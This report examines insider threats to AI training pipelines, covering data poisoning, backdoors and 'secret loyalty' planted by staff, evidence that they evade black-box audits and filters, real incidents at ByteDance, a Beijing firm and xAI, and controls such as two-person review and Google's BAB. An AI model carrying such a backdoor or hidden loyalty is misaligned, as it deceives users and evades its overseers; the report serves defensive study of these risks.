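# Monitoring researchers who have privileged access to AI training systems

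## What a researcher with write access can change, and how access is controlled

Companies that build large AI models have to let some of their staff change the training pipeline, which consists of the data, the code, the settings, the graders that score the model's answers, and the computers that run all of it. The pipeline produces the model weights, a very large file of numbers learned in training. A researcher or engineer who can alter any part of the pipeline, rather than only read or copy it, has write access. Privileged access means having permissions beyond those of ordinary staff. Researchers and engineers need these permissions to do their jobs, but one of them could also use them to damage a model or plant behavior in it that colleagues and users would not notice.

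Security specialists call a person in this position an insider. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uses the term broadly for anyone who has, or once had, authorized access to an organization's resources, including a repair person with a badge. This report concerns a smaller group, the people with legitimate access to the training pipeline. Banks, nuclear sites and software companies have long had to oversee people they also have to trust. How much of their practice would work at an AI company, and how much of it staff should have to accept, depends first on what insiders with access to the pipeline can do.

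### The pipeline, stage by stage

To start building a model, staff collect trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models read) from web pages, books and computer code, then filter out spam and other unwanted material. Someone with write access at this stage can add or remove documents, or alter the filters. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering with AI models, treats replacing or quietly weakening a filter as an attack in its own right, because bad data can then get through later.

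The next stage is pretraining, the long run in which the model learns to predict the next token. At this stage a person can change the training code, the settings, or the mix and order of the data. Banerjee and Aarne do not analyze bugs and inefficiencies in the training machinery, but they call them "quite plausible" as a way to slow a company down. An intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has already interfered with its training jobs.

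Pretraining produces a model that predicts text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. In post-training, staff show the model examples of good answers and then set it tasks. Graders, which may be people, programs or other models, score its attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Someone with write access to the examples can change what the model imitates, and someone with write access to a grader can change what training strengthens. Banerjee and Aarne think post-training suits an insider best. Much pretraining data is public, so an outsider can try to poison it by posting things on the web, but has little control over whether a model is trained on them. Post-training data comes mostly from private sources, so tampering with it generally takes an insider. Banerjee and Aarne also suspect that companies vet post-training data less strictly, which is a reasonable guess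 based on the idea that companies worry about the internet and may overlook their own staff.

Throughout training, the pipeline saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's current weights. Someone who can write to the storage could edit the weights or replace the whole file. Crude edits, such as setting weights to zero or adding random noise, make the model's error score jump away from the curve that developers routinely log. A substitute model that the attacker trained separately might not cause such a jump, and Banerjee and Aarne worry more about these swaps than about edits.

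The last stage is release. Staff pick a checkpoint, attach a system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before each conversation) and load both onto the servers that answer the public. Someone with write access at this stage can change which model people get, or its system prompt, without touching the training. Colleagues who notice the change can quickly restore the old version, which they can't do for something the model learned months earlier in pretraining.

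### Theft, sabotage and subversion

Much of the concern about security at AI companies has been about theft of model weights. In information security, keeping the weights secret is called confidentiality, and preventing unauthorized changes to the weights and everything used to produce them is called integrity. Banerjee and Aarne argue, with some justification, that integrity has received less attention. RAND, the US research institute, has published a framework for protecting weights from theft, but nothing comparable existed for protecting them from tampering.

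Read access and write access call for different precautions. A researcher who can only read the weights can steal them but cannot poison them, while one who can add training examples may be able to poison the model without touching the weights. Capping how much data can leave the company's network helps prevent theft, but it does not stop someone from adding a malicious document to the training data.

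Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on integrity into sabotage, which is tampering meant to make a model or training run fail or perform worse, and subversion, which is tampering meant to make the model secretly serve the tamperer's ends. The crudest form of subversion is a general slant, such as a bias toward one government's view of the world, which testers can find by asking enough political questions. A backdoor is harder to find because the hidden behavior appears only in response to a chosen trigger. In the most advanced form, which Banerjee and Aarne call a sophisticated secret loyalty, the model works for the tamperer on its own initiative, without a trigger. They judged the models of their time incapable of this but expected that to change.

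Sabotage is usually the easier of the two to notice, because it aims to make something worse and developers measure performance constantly. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured the effect of corrupted pretraining data. They trained pairs of models that were identical except that one model in each pair had a share of bad data, and found that the loss of quality on clean text grew with that share along a fairly regular curve. This result is hard to use as an alarm, because a company has no clean twin of its largest training run to compare against. If the run turns out slightly worse than hoped, the cause may be sabotage or something ordinary.

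### Why tampering is harder to see than a bug

Engineers can check the training pipeline's code for tampering in the same ways they check it for ordinary bugs. They can read the code, use tools that flag suspect lines, and rerun the program to reproduce a failure. However, a malicious change may look like a careless mistake.

Changes to training data are hard to trace. No line in a model corresponds to a particular behavior, because behavior comes from billions of small adjustments made over trillions of tokens. Banerjee and Aarne write that a poisoned example can leave "no obvious fingerprints in the final system." Training is also not fully repeatable, so an auditor who retrains the model and gets different weights has learned very little about whether someone tampered with it.

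Testing the finished model does not fill the gap. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, studied the problem for several years in a program called TrojAI. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that backdoors lie dormant through normal tests, that nobody can yet remove one with certainty, and that the traditional ways of detecting them are not practical on large language models. It also found that models pick up backdoor-like weaknesses with no attacker involved, by learning false shortcuts such as associating cows with grass. So even a tester who finds something odd may not be able to tell whether anybody put it there.

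In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave models a hidden loyalty to a particular politician and then tested them from the outside. Their standard tests found nothing unless the testers already knew whom the model served, and found little even then. Checking the training data did turn up poisoned examples, but less cleanly as their share of the data fell, and the lowest share tested, about 3%, is still high. The results still suggest that a company looking for tampering has better odds if it examines the training data and who supplied it than if it tests the finished model.

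### The 250-document study

The best-known study of how much poisoned text an attacker would have to add to a model's training data is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. For a large model, even a small percentage is more text than an attacker could plausibly supply, so the threat seemed likely to shrink as models grew.

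Souly and colleagues fixed the number of poisoned documents instead. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (individual weights), using roughly 20 tokens of text per parameter. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double that amount of text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions, and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

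The researchers tried to plant a backdoor that would make a model produce gibberish when it met a trigger phrase. They chose this harmless behavior because they could measure it directly in a freshly pretrained model, using perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes harder to predict. They counted a rise of 50 as a success. The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, even though the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens, made up 0.00016% of the training data. Smaller experiments with later training on curated examples also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data.

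This result is limited because the models were small and gibberish on cue is about the simplest backdoor there is. In a side experiment, further training on clean data weakened a similar backdoor, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether theirs would survive the post-training used for commercial models. Anthropic wrote in its own account of the work that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behavior. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise says that the result makes poisoning of the data pipeline more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could install a complex behavior in a frontier model.

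One of these gaps has since narrowed. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that more dangerous backdoors planted in pretraining can survive clean post-training in models of up to 4 billion parameters, and that ordinary capability tests did not detect them. However, their main result used 0.1% of the data, or about 100 million tokens, which is far more than 420,000.

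Banerjee and Aarne carry the 250-document figure up to the scale of a frontier model and ask what a filter would do to it. They assume a model of 5 trillion parameters, which at 20 tokens per parameter calls for 100 trillion tokens of text, and a filter that removes 99.9% of poison. Their sum goes like this:

- 250 documents × 1,150 tokens ≈ 287,000 tokens that have to reach the model
- 287,000 ÷ 0.001 (the fraction that gets past the filter) ≈ 287 million tokens that the attacker has to supply
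- 287 million ÷ 100 trillion ≈ 0.00029% of the training data

They take this as a sign that filters need extraordinary accuracy. The arithmetic is right, but a lot hangs on its first line. The imagined model is nearly 400 times larger than the largest one that Souly and colleagues trained, and nobody has shown that 250 documents would do anything to it. (Souly and colleagues also give a higher average length, 1,680 tokens, which would bring the answer to 0.00042%. Nothing turns on that.)

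If the study shows that the number of poisoned documents matters and their share of the data does not, then the percentage is also an odd cause for alarm. The filter has raised the number an attacker needs from 250 to 250,000. That is a serious obstacle for a stranger posting text on the web, but it does not stop an employee who can add documents after the filter has run. Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favors the defender, because the attacker has to commit first and the defender can inspect the data and the model afterwards. An insider who knows how the inspection works, or who carries it out, reduces that advantage. Filters mostly defend against outsiders, so a company needs other defenses against insiders.

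### The basic controls

Seven measures cover most of what an employer can do. Some prevent a bad change, some detect it afterwards, and some deter a person from trying.

| Control | What it means | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Each person has only the access that their current work needs | Prevents |
| Separation of duties | No one person can both carry out a task and check it | Prevents, deters |
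| Two-person rule | A second authorized person approves or witnesses an action | Prevents, deters |
| Code review | Someone other than the author reads and approves a change before it takes effect | Prevents, deters |
| Logging | Systems record who did what and when; in a tamper-evident log, nobody can alter an entry without the alteration showing | Detects, deters |
| Anomaly detection | Software searches for behavior that departs from a person's or group's usual pattern | Detects |
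| Vetting | The employer looks into a person's background before granting access, and sometimes again later | Prevents |

The two-person rule, also called dual authorization, dual control, two-party authorization or multi-party access control, is a form of separation of duties. NIST, the US standards agency, says any authorized user can start the operation and any other authorized user can complete it. NIST's *dual authorization* entry is stricter and requires two people "each capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorized security procedures" in the task at hand. Most colleagues would qualify to review a ten-line change to a program, but it is not obvious that anybody qualifies to review a batch of 40,000 new training examples. An approver who glances at the file names and clicks "yes" satisfies the rule formally without checking the examples.

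Two approvers can also conspire, so the NIST text reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization* advises organizations to consider rotating them. It also advises considering the risk of requiring two approvals where safety depends on an immediate response. The usual solution is an emergency override, which lets someone skip the control in a crisis but leaves a record and triggers a later check. Separation of duties also applies to the people who do the monitoring. According to the NIST text in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, those who administer access should not also administer the audits. At an AI company, the engineer who grants permissions on the training cluster should not also manage its logs.

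Detection is enough where the company can reverse the damage, such as when a log reveals a swapped checkpoint the next morning and the model is still in testing. The log mainly helps investigators if the model has already been answering millions of people for half a year.

Deterrence depends on what insiders believe will happen to them, and the legal threat is weaker than one might expect. Banerjee and Aarne note that US espionage law clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. In other cases, prosecutors would probably use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no court that has tested that law against an employee who subverts a model through access the company gave them.

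*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry and government, includes vetting adapted to sensitive AI work in its agenda. Vetting is the only one of the seven that assesses the person rather than their actions, which makes it the most intrusive for people who have done nothing wrong.

None of these controls binds everyone equally. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives, who can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need, and pressure the people who review them. A two-person rule that works well for a company's junior researchers may not stop its chief executive.

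### Motives and honest mistakes

Lists of insider motives mostly overlap. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists personal grievance, misguided ideology, and espionage or sabotage on behalf of a foreign state. CISA describes the aggrieved employee in more detail, as someone who wants to "get even" over a missed promotion or bonus, or over being fired.

The lists of motives disagree about money. CISA, writing about organizations of every kind, names personal gain as a leading motive. Banerjee and Aarne discount it for backdoor attacks, because criminals earn more from ransomware or from selling stolen weights than they could from a backdoored model. But their argument is about criminal groups. An employee who would never think of planting a backdoor for profit might still do it if recruited and paid by a state, even if there is no open market for backdoored models.

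Researchers can also cause harm without intending to. CISA counts negligence and accidents as insider threats alongside malice, and MeriTalk, a government technology news site, quoted the agency in January 2026 warning that "simple human errors can open the door" to attackers. There are many ways to make such errors in a training pipeline. In the title of an April 2026 post, Alex Mallen and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, charged that Anthropic had "repeatedly accidentally trained against" its models' chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers, and that this showed inadequate processes.

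The same controls catch both deliberate tampering and mistakes. The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties*, a state government's guidance for its own computer systems, lists both benefits, since a would-be fraudster has to find an accomplice and errors become less common. Deliberate tampering may well be rare, and a control that helps only against saboteurs is hard to justify to the people who work under it every day. A control that also catches a wrong setting before it ruins a month of training is much easier to defend, and it does not require anyone to treat colleagues as suspects.

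### When a control is proportionate

Every control has drawbacks. Banerjee and Aarne want more controls but concede that many impose "significant productivity taxes" and that the friction keeps companies from adopting them. Some also reduce staff privacy.

Whether a control is proportionate depends on four things: how large the harm is that it guards against, how much it reduces that harm, what it costs in time and privacy, and whether a milder measure would do nearly as well. The first three fit into a rough inequality. If p is the chance of the harm over some period, H its size, r the fraction of the risk that the control removes, and C the cost over the same period, the control is worth having when

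p × H × r > C

Here r must mean the reduction beyond what existing controls achieve. A second approver adds a lot where nobody checks, but rather little where three people already do. The fourth condition is separate from the formula because a control can satisfy the inequality by a wide margin and still be the wrong choice if a gentler one has almost the same r.

Nobody has a good estimate of p for AI companies, so the inequality can't show by itself whether a control is justified. It is more useful for comparing controls. One example is a rule that two people must approve any change to the model the public uses. Such changes are few, the harm from a bad one could be very large, and the approver learns nothing about a colleague except that they want to release a model. Another is software that records every researcher's screen all day. It might eventually catch the same tampering if somebody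 watched the recordings, but it would also record messages to a doctor, job applications and complaints about the boss. A company that already had the approval rule would need a very good reason to add this software.

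## Insider changes at ByteDance and xAI

Most of what outsiders know about tampering by staff at AI companies comes from a handful of incidents. Four are publicly documented in enough detail to reconstruct: the disruption of training jobs at ByteDance in 2024, a mass deletion at another Beijing company the same year, and two changes in 2025 to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI.

### The intern at ByteDance

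Tian Keyu, a student at Peking University, had been an intern at ByteDance since 2021. According to Xu's *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern* (2024), the company alleged in a notice of 5 November 2024 that he had tampered with code in June and July to disrupt model training, apparently out of frustration over how his team shared its resources. ByteDance dismissed him in August, reported him to his university and two industry anti-fraud alliances, then sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), plus 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. A Beijing district court accepted the case on 25 November. Mo and Goh reported for Reuters that Chinese companies often sue employees, but rarely an intern and rarely for so much.

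*The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (Rogelberg, 2024) described posts already circulating on Chinese social media, which claimed that the intern had planted something like a virus, cost the company up to $10 million, and sat through meetings about the damage "pretending to be clueless." ByteDance confirmed the dismissal but called the claims of huge losses and 8,000 GPUs (the chips that do the training) "seriously exaggerated," and said that its large models, commercial projects and online business were unaffected. The headline of Rogelberg's article, in Fortune, still gave the $10 million as fact. ByteDance later sought damages of about a ninth of that amount.

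The court rejected ByteDance's 8-million-yuan claim and its demand for an apology, according to *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), by 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of the Chinese news site Phoenix. Bloomberg saw a ruling that ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit all his wages, according to the same desk's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). Tian says that the 500,000 yuan equals three years of intern pay plus some legal costs, so it may already include the forfeited wages. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026. Nobody has published the ruling, and outsiders can't tell from the finding of breach alone which acts the judges considered proven or how long those acts went on.

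Tian gave his own version on a podcast in October 2026. By then he had won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and raised nearly $30 million for a startup, so neither the dismissal nor the reports to the alliances had kept investors away. Former colleagues answered the podcast with a long written statement. 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), from a Chinese technology outlet, sets both accounts beside ByteDance's notices, and they differ on nearly everything:

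| | ByteDance | Former colleagues | Tian |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long it lasted | June and July 2024 | March to the end of July 2024 | About five times in about ten days |
| What he did | Wrote and altered code to attack training jobs | Altered shared training software and model files so that the failures looked random | Ran a program, written with GPT's help, that stopped or froze jobs |
| Whose work suffered | A research project in the commercial technology team | Two projects, LlamaGen (images) and Goku (video) | One other intern |
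| Why | Unhappy with the allocation of resources | Competition for GPUs | The other intern was shutting down colleagues' jobs |

Tian therefore admits the main allegation, that he deliberately interfered with a colleague's training jobs. He calls it fighting violence with violence and says he has never denied what he did. This seems to contradict a 2024 TechNode report that he had repeatedly denied involvement and that his denials prompted the lawsuit.

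How much further it went is uncertain. The colleagues' statement includes code, internal records and the names of people who vouch for it (five according to 字母榜, three according to 凤凰网科技). 凤凰网科技 looked up the three and found that they had been interns at ByteDance and that two were joint first authors of the Goku paper. The people named were therefore well placed to know, but they are also the injured party, and no court has tested what they say. ByteDance's figure of two months falls between the extremes. The company had the logs, but it also had a reason to play down the affair in public and, once it sued, to exaggerate it.

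The motive is also unclear. The colleagues themselves said LlamaGen used fewer than 100 GPUs, so competition for GPUs is a weaker explanation for an attack on it in March than for an attack on Goku in June, when the company began directing GPUs to that video project.

If the colleagues are right, the tampering stayed hidden because it looked like an accidental failure. Large training jobs fail for many innocent reasons, and engineers who see an intermittent fault have to rule out the hardware, the data, the settings and the code one at a time. The colleagues say Goku's training stopped every day or two at first, and later would barely run for two or three hours. Staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching it around the clock. Tian was in the group chat and the meetings where staff compared theories, and the colleagues believe he adjusted his methods to whatever they planned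 to check next.

On 30 July 2024, a team member found altered code by chance in the training software on one machine. The login records showed that only the machine's owner and Tian had logged in to it. Tian said he had wanted to study the code, and the team did not pursue the matter further that day. On 31 July, another colleague found a collection of suspicious programs in Tian's personal folder, and the security team took over.

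A colleague noticed the changes, partly by luck, after about two months by ByteDance's dates, or four or five months by the colleagues' dates. The login records were useful once somebody had a reason to read them, but nobody had one until 30 July.

Code review would probably have missed much of the alleged tampering, because reviewers read the changes people submit, and much of the tampering was to copies of software already installed on the machines. Least privilege fits the case better, since an intern has little need to replace shared software on machines that run other people's jobs. A daily automatic check of installed files against known good copies would have shortened the incident to about a day.

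It could also have been caught earlier, in the LlamaGen phase, when one of the project's authors fixed a strange fault by downloading a fresh copy of a model that the project relied on. Nobody worked out what was wrong with the old copy. Comparing the two files would have shown that one had been changed.

Tian's version suggests a different remedy. He says that the other intern had administrator rights and used them to stop colleagues' programs, and that complaints to the team leader led nowhere. If that is true, two interns could halt other people's training almost whenever they wanted. Scheduling software could have enforced each person's share of the GPUs and let only a job's owner or an on-duty administrator stop it. That would have prevented most of the dispute and kept the interns from stopping other people's jobs, without anyone having to watch them.

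The colleagues also allege that the image model Tian offered for daily testing inside the company was an existing open-source model, not the one he was supposed to be training. This allegation concerns honesty about results more than sabotage. Neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded to it when Phoenix published its report. A provenance record linking the model on the test server to the training run that produced it would settle such a question in minutes.

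### The engineer who deleted 89 terabytes

The other Beijing case went through the criminal courts and is much better documented. The OECD's incident database has an entry on it, *Engineer Deliberately Deletes 89TB of AI Data, Halting Company Projects*, but this consists of a few AI-generated sentences and omits the dates and the length of the prison term. 华龙网's *员工为干私活腾空间用代码17小时删光公司89TB数据，被判赔20.4万元* (2026) gives the details. It is reprinted from the newspaper of China's prosecutors, who won the case, so it presents their side.

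The engineer, surnamed Wang, worked on AI-generated short dramas at a company that the prosecutors do not name. In the summer of 2024, the company moved his department's data to a new server cluster. It told the staff three times to take their files off the old cluster and warned them that they would no longer have the right to use it. Everyone in the department, including Wang, acknowledged the message, but Wang's old login still worked.

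At about 4 p.m. on 3 September, Wang logged in to the old cluster and found that his department's folder was gone. He opened the AI games department's folder and tried to list its contents, but gave up when the system was slow to respond. He then entered a command that deletes everything in a folder without asking for confirmation, and went home. The deletion ran for more than 17 hours before operations staff noticed a problem, traced it to his computer and stopped the deletion.

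The folder held the games department's models and their training data. The department halted all development for almost 20 days to repair the damage and recovered most of the files. According to an audit, the damage cost about 160,000 yuan in wages and 40,000 yuan in computing.

Wang said he had mistakenly thought the company had abandoned the old cluster. Prosecutors produced chat messages in which he arranged to train models for an outside acquaintance on his employer's machines and mentioned someone who had lost a job over something similar. They argued that he had wiped the folder to make room for this private work. The court accepted their case, sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison for damaging a computer information system, and ordered him to pay about 204,000 yuan in damages. He lost his appeal on 26 June 2026. *北京首例破坏AI模型刑案落槌* (2026), a brief report in the business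 daily 每日经济新闻, gives the same sentence and calls the case Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model.

The messages are strong evidence that Wang was misusing the company's computers. They are weaker evidence that he knew what he was destroying, since prosecutors say he stopped waiting for the file list before it appeared. But he either knew he was in another department's folder or could have learned this from its name.

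Wang went to prison over a loss less than half the sum that Tian has to pay in a civil case. The judgment matters legally to other AI companies mainly because the court treated a model still in development, together with its training system, as a computer information system, and counted the computing used for recovery as part of the loss. That may deter people, but Wang's department had already lost its right to use the cluster, so the judgment is a weaker guide to what would happen to a researcher who did damage through access the company meant them to have.

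Any of several measures would have prevented the deletion. The company could have closed the old accounts on the day the move ended, or set permissions so that one department couldn't erase another's files. It could also have required a second person to approve very large deletions, with little disruption, because few people need to delete tens of terabytes at once. A simple alarm would have saved most of the data if it had led someone to stop the command early. The command deleted 89 terabytes in 17 hours, so at a steady rate, stopping it after one hour would have saved roughly 94% of the data. In December 2025, more than a year after the deletion, the prosecutors sent the company recommendations on access controls, backups, emergency response and staff training.

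### Two changes to Grok's prompt

In both incidents at xAI, somebody edited the system prompt, the text that the trained model receives before each conversation. Neither incident involved training or changed the model's weights.

In February 2025, users of X, Musk's social network, found a line in Grok's prompt instructing it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, said that an employee had added the line "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation," according to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. Babuschkin added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, that Musk had played no part, and that xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out. He did not say how long it had been there. "If you ask me, the system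 is working as it should," he wrote. This is a generous reading, because although it helped that users could see the prompt, the system also allowed one employee to change a public chatbot's instructions alone and relied on people outside the company to catch it.

Another such change occurred at xAI at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, according to a company statement that VentureBeat reproduced. The new text directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. Users soon found the chatbot bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim with little evidence behind it, in reply to questions about topics such as business software. xAI had reversed the change by the time it published the statement the next day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The statement did not give the time of the reversal.

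xAI wrote that somebody had "circumvented" its existing code review for prompt changes. That could mean several things. The person may have abused an emergency override, or found a colleague who approved the change without reading it, or simply had permission to publish without approval. In that last case the review was a custom that staff could ignore, unlike the one at Google, where software refuses a change that a second person has not approved. A barrier of that kind would have stopped both of xAI's incidents unless the approver was careless or complicit. A program that compared the live prompt with the last approved version every few minutes would have cut the May incident to a fraction of its length.

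The company promised three remedies:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change.
- It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review.
- It would set up a team to respond at any hour to bad answers that automated systems missed.

Only the added checks are meant to prevent an unauthorized change. Publishing prompts and having a monitoring team help people catch one sooner. Publishing prompts was less new than it sounds, since Babuschkin had already credited the open prompts in February. It is also the only promise that outsiders can readily verify, and only in part, because they can see whether xAI posts a prompt but not whether its servers use the same text. Outsiders can't see the internal checks or the monitoring team, and even a long period without incidents would be poor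 evidence that they worked, because it might only mean that nobody had tried to make an unauthorized change.

The public also does not know who made the May change. xAI named no one, and its statement did not explicitly attribute the change to an employee. VentureBeat considered a political stunt, a disgruntled employee and a botched experiment all possible, and noted that Musk had amplified similar claims about South Africa. No public evidence ties Musk to the edit. Grok generated a reply to a user blaming a "rogue employee", but the reply is worthless as evidence because a chatbot has no access to information about who edits its prompt. The uncertainty matters for the choice of remedy, because an executive may be able to override a rule that binds engineers.

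### Incidents that stay out of the record

All four incidents had visible effects. Training jobs crashed, files disappeared, and a chatbot talked about South Africa when people asked it about software. Staff stopped the deletion within a day, and users noticed the May prompt change about as quickly. The sabotage at ByteDance, which looked like unreliable equipment, probably lasted for months. None of the four involved a backdoor or other subversion planted through training, where the tamperer would want everything to seem normal.

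For an incident to become public, someone has to notice a problem, trace it to a person and not to a fault, and then let the outside world know. If N incidents take place, and d, t and s are the chances of getting past each of these steps, the number that the public can expect to hear about is

N × d × t × s

If each chance were one half, four known incidents would suggest about 32 in total. I made up the one-half values for illustration, and nobody knows the true ones. For a skillful backdoor, d may be close to zero, and then the public record would show no such attacks even if companies had suffered fifty.

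Disclosure is selective too. ByteDance dismissed Tian in August 2024 but confirmed it publicly only in October, after rumors had spread. The company that lost 89 terabytes remains unnamed, and its case is known because prosecutors wanted to publicize it. xAI had to disclose its case because its chatbot's faulty responses were public. If an employer catches someone altering post-training data, fires them and keeps quiet, the case will not appear in a database such as the OECD's, which depends on press coverage. Published records may also be incomplete or inconsistent. The OECD's entry on the unnamed company omits that it recovered most of its data, and press reports disagree about whether Tian was a doctoral or a master's student.

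The known motives are mostly petty. They include a quarrel over GPUs, a wish for disk space, and an employee's idea of what would help the boss. These cases don't rule out spies and patient saboteurs at AI companies, because people who plan are harder to catch than people who act on impulse. The cases do show that companies left old logins active, let one person publish alone, and gave interns power over each other's work, but we can't use them to estimate how likely a serious attack is. Even the ByteDance case was nearly missed. If nobody had opened the right file on 30 July 2024, the team might have kept blaming the machines.

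## Google's rule that no one ships code alone

At Google, software checks each new program before it runs, and can refuse to start it if nobody but the author has approved the code. Google calls this check Binary Authorization for Borg, or BAB. A binary is a program in the form a machine executes, and Borg is the system that starts programs across Google's data centers. When Google (2019) announced BAB publicly, it listed lower insider risk among the benefits. At xAI, somebody got around the review process for prompt changes.

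### From a proposed change to a running program

Google describes the process in a technical paper last updated in May 2024. Suppose an engineer wants to change how a mail service handles attachments.

1. The engineer submits the change to the shared repository that holds most of Google's source code. At least one other engineer has to approve it, and the owners of the mail service have to agree.
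2. A build system turns the approved source code into a program. It runs in a locked-down environment, apart from the employees who request builds, so that they can't slip anything in along the way.
3. The build system signs a provenance record. This lists the source code, any other software that went into the program, the build settings, and a hash of the result, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
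4. Someone responsible for running the mail service asks Borg to start the program. Borg's central controller consults BAB, which compares the program with the service's policy.
5. If the program meets the policy, the controller issues a cryptographic certificate, which the program needs to identify itself to other Google services, and Borg starts it. If not, Borg refuses, even when the person asking normally has the right to run the service.

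By default, the policy requires that BAB can trace the program to readable source code, which Google keeps for at least 18 months. The code must also come from the repository, which generally means that somebody reviewed it. Launch settings need the same review, because they can change what a harmless program does. An engineer can't quietly loosen the policy either, since Google treats policy edits as code changes that need review.

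Blocking a program at launch is one of BAB's two enforcement modes. The other, continuous validation, checks running programs against the current policies at least once a day. BAB alerts the owners of any programs that fail but does not shut those programs down. In rare cases, a service with a good justification can opt out of blocking, and BAB then only sends alerts.

In an outage, engineers may need to run a fix before anyone has time to review it. They can set an emergency flag that overrides the block, but they have to write a justification. BAB then logs the details, including a reference to a snapshot of the code, and notifies both the team that owns the service and Google's central security team. An insider could abuse the override to run malicious code for a while, but not secretly. In that case the notice to the security team matters more, because the insider may be on the team that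 owns the service.

Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) is mainly designed to stop employees who act alone, so two engineers who conspire can still get a change through. Google also concedes that it often lacks the same review for changes that outside developers make to open-source code.

A more important limit for AI companies is that Google designed BAB mainly to protect user data. Services without access to sensitive data may run under a looser policy or with BAB turned off. But a training experiment might read no user data and still write a checkpoint that ends up in a product. A company that adapted BAB for training would have to sort jobs by what they can change as well as what they can read.

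### The public standard

Google put the key ideas of BAB into a public standard called SLSA (pronounced "salsa"), short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts. Its current version is 1.2. SLSA (2025) announced that version in November 2025 with a new set of requirements, the Source Track, for how organizations write, review and manage source code. The older Build Track covers how they turn the code into a program. SLSA's *Source* sets out four levels:

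| Source level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the code in a version control system, which stores every revision |
| 2 | Preserve the full history and issue a provenance record for each revision |
| 3 | Have the system enforce the organization's own rules on chosen branches (lines of development) |
| 4 | Have two trusted persons agree to every change to a protected branch |

SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organization has authorized to propose and approve changes. If a trusted person writes a change, one other trusted person must approve it. Changes from anyone else need approval from two trusted reviewers. The approval must cover the final version, so an author can't get a harmless draft approved and then add something to it. The system must also show reviewers clearly what they are approving. For plain text, it must show the lines that changed. For other files,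 such as images, SLSA recommends a readable display but doesn't require one.

Controls also have to run without gaps. If a company switches off two-party review for an afternoon, it has to restart its record of continuous review from a later revision. This gives outsiders some protection against a company that follows the rule only when convenient.

SLSA does not guarantee code quality or cover organizations that intentionally produce malicious software. Level 4 shows that a second person agreed to a change, but not how carefully that person read it.

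### What reviewers catch

In *Modern Code Review* (2018), Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues studied how Google's staff review code. They analyzed logs of about 9 million changes from January 2014 to July 2016, interviewed 12 employees, and surveyed 44 engineers about a change they had recently made. The median change altered 24 lines and had one reviewer. The median review took less than four hours from start to finish, compared with about 15 to 24 hours in earlier studies of projects at Microsoft.

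Developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week reviewing code, or 8% of a 40-hour week. For the 25,000 developers who used the system, that comes to 80,000 hours a week, the equivalent of 2,000 full-time reviewers.

One of Google's first employees, who introduced code review there, told the researchers that its main purpose was to make developers write code that others could understand, so security wasn't the main reason. All 44 survey respondents considered code review valuable in general, but only two said that the comments on their recent change had found a bug. Most changes drew no comments beyond the approval. Most of the code may have been fine, or many reviewers may have barely looked at it.

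Experiments with planted flaws are better evidence, because the researchers know what a careful reader should find. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) tested 146 participants, most of them with at least three years of professional experience. Each reviewed about 140 lines of code for managing employees' vacations. For 80 of them, the code had an SQL injection flaw, which lets an outsider slip commands into a database. The other 66 got code that failed to reject negative numbers. Across both groups, 80 people missed the flaw in their first review. The researchers then warned the participants that the code contained a vulnerability and let them look again, and 60 of those 80 still did not find it.

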